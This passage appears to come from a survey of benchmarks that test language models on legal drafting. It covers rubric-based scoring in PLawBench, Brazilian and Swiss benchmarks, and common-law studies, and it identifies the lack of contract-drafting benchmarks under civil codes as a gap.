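A pleading has to help one side, so a good one may differ a lot from the one the real lawyer filed. CaseGen nevertheless compares a drafted defence with the real defence. For PLawBench's 40 drafting questions, Shi and colleagues wrote rubrics that suit the task better. A model drafting for the plaintiff earns marks for choosing the right court and parties and the most favourable cause of action. A model drafting for the defendant earns marks for replacing the plaintiff's account of the legal relationship with a more favourable one. A defence for Chen that argued Zhao was also careless could score well under these rubrics even if Chen's real lawyer did not make that argument.

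Drafting benchmarks appear to be rare in civil-law countries other than China. The closest to the Chinese ones is probably OAB-Bench, which uses the written part of the Brazilian bar exam, where candidates must draft a document such as a claim or an appeal. SCALE, a Swiss benchmark from 2023, includes a task in which a model writes a court's reasoning from the facts. Neither tests a range of pleadings and judgments as the Chinese benchmarks do.

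More of the work on pleadings concerns common-law countries, and it applies only partly to civil-law ones. *BriefMe* (2025) tests whether models can help with American court briefs, including by finding earlier decisions that support an argument. A civil-law version would have to start from the provision that gives the client a claim. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), evaluators compared consumer complaints written by people and by models, and often praised the human drafts for their strategy and attention to detail. Consumer complaints exist in civil-law countries too, so this comparison would be easy to repeat there.

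Contracts are the largest gap, since no established benchmark seems to test contract drafting under a civil code. The Indian study cites Giampieri (2024), who found that model-written contracts were often incomplete or contained clauses that were redundant or didn't apply in the legal system concerned. Codified law makes redundant and inapplicable clauses more likely. A code fills many gaps in a contract automatically, so a clause that an English lawyer needs may be superfluous in Germany or China. It also forbids some clauses. Article 506 of China's Civil Code, for example, voids clauses that exclude liability for injuring the other party. A scorer that compared a draft with a reference contract would miss this kind of error if the rest of the wording matched. A lawyer from the country concerned would have to write a rubric that lists the mandatory rules for each type of contract.
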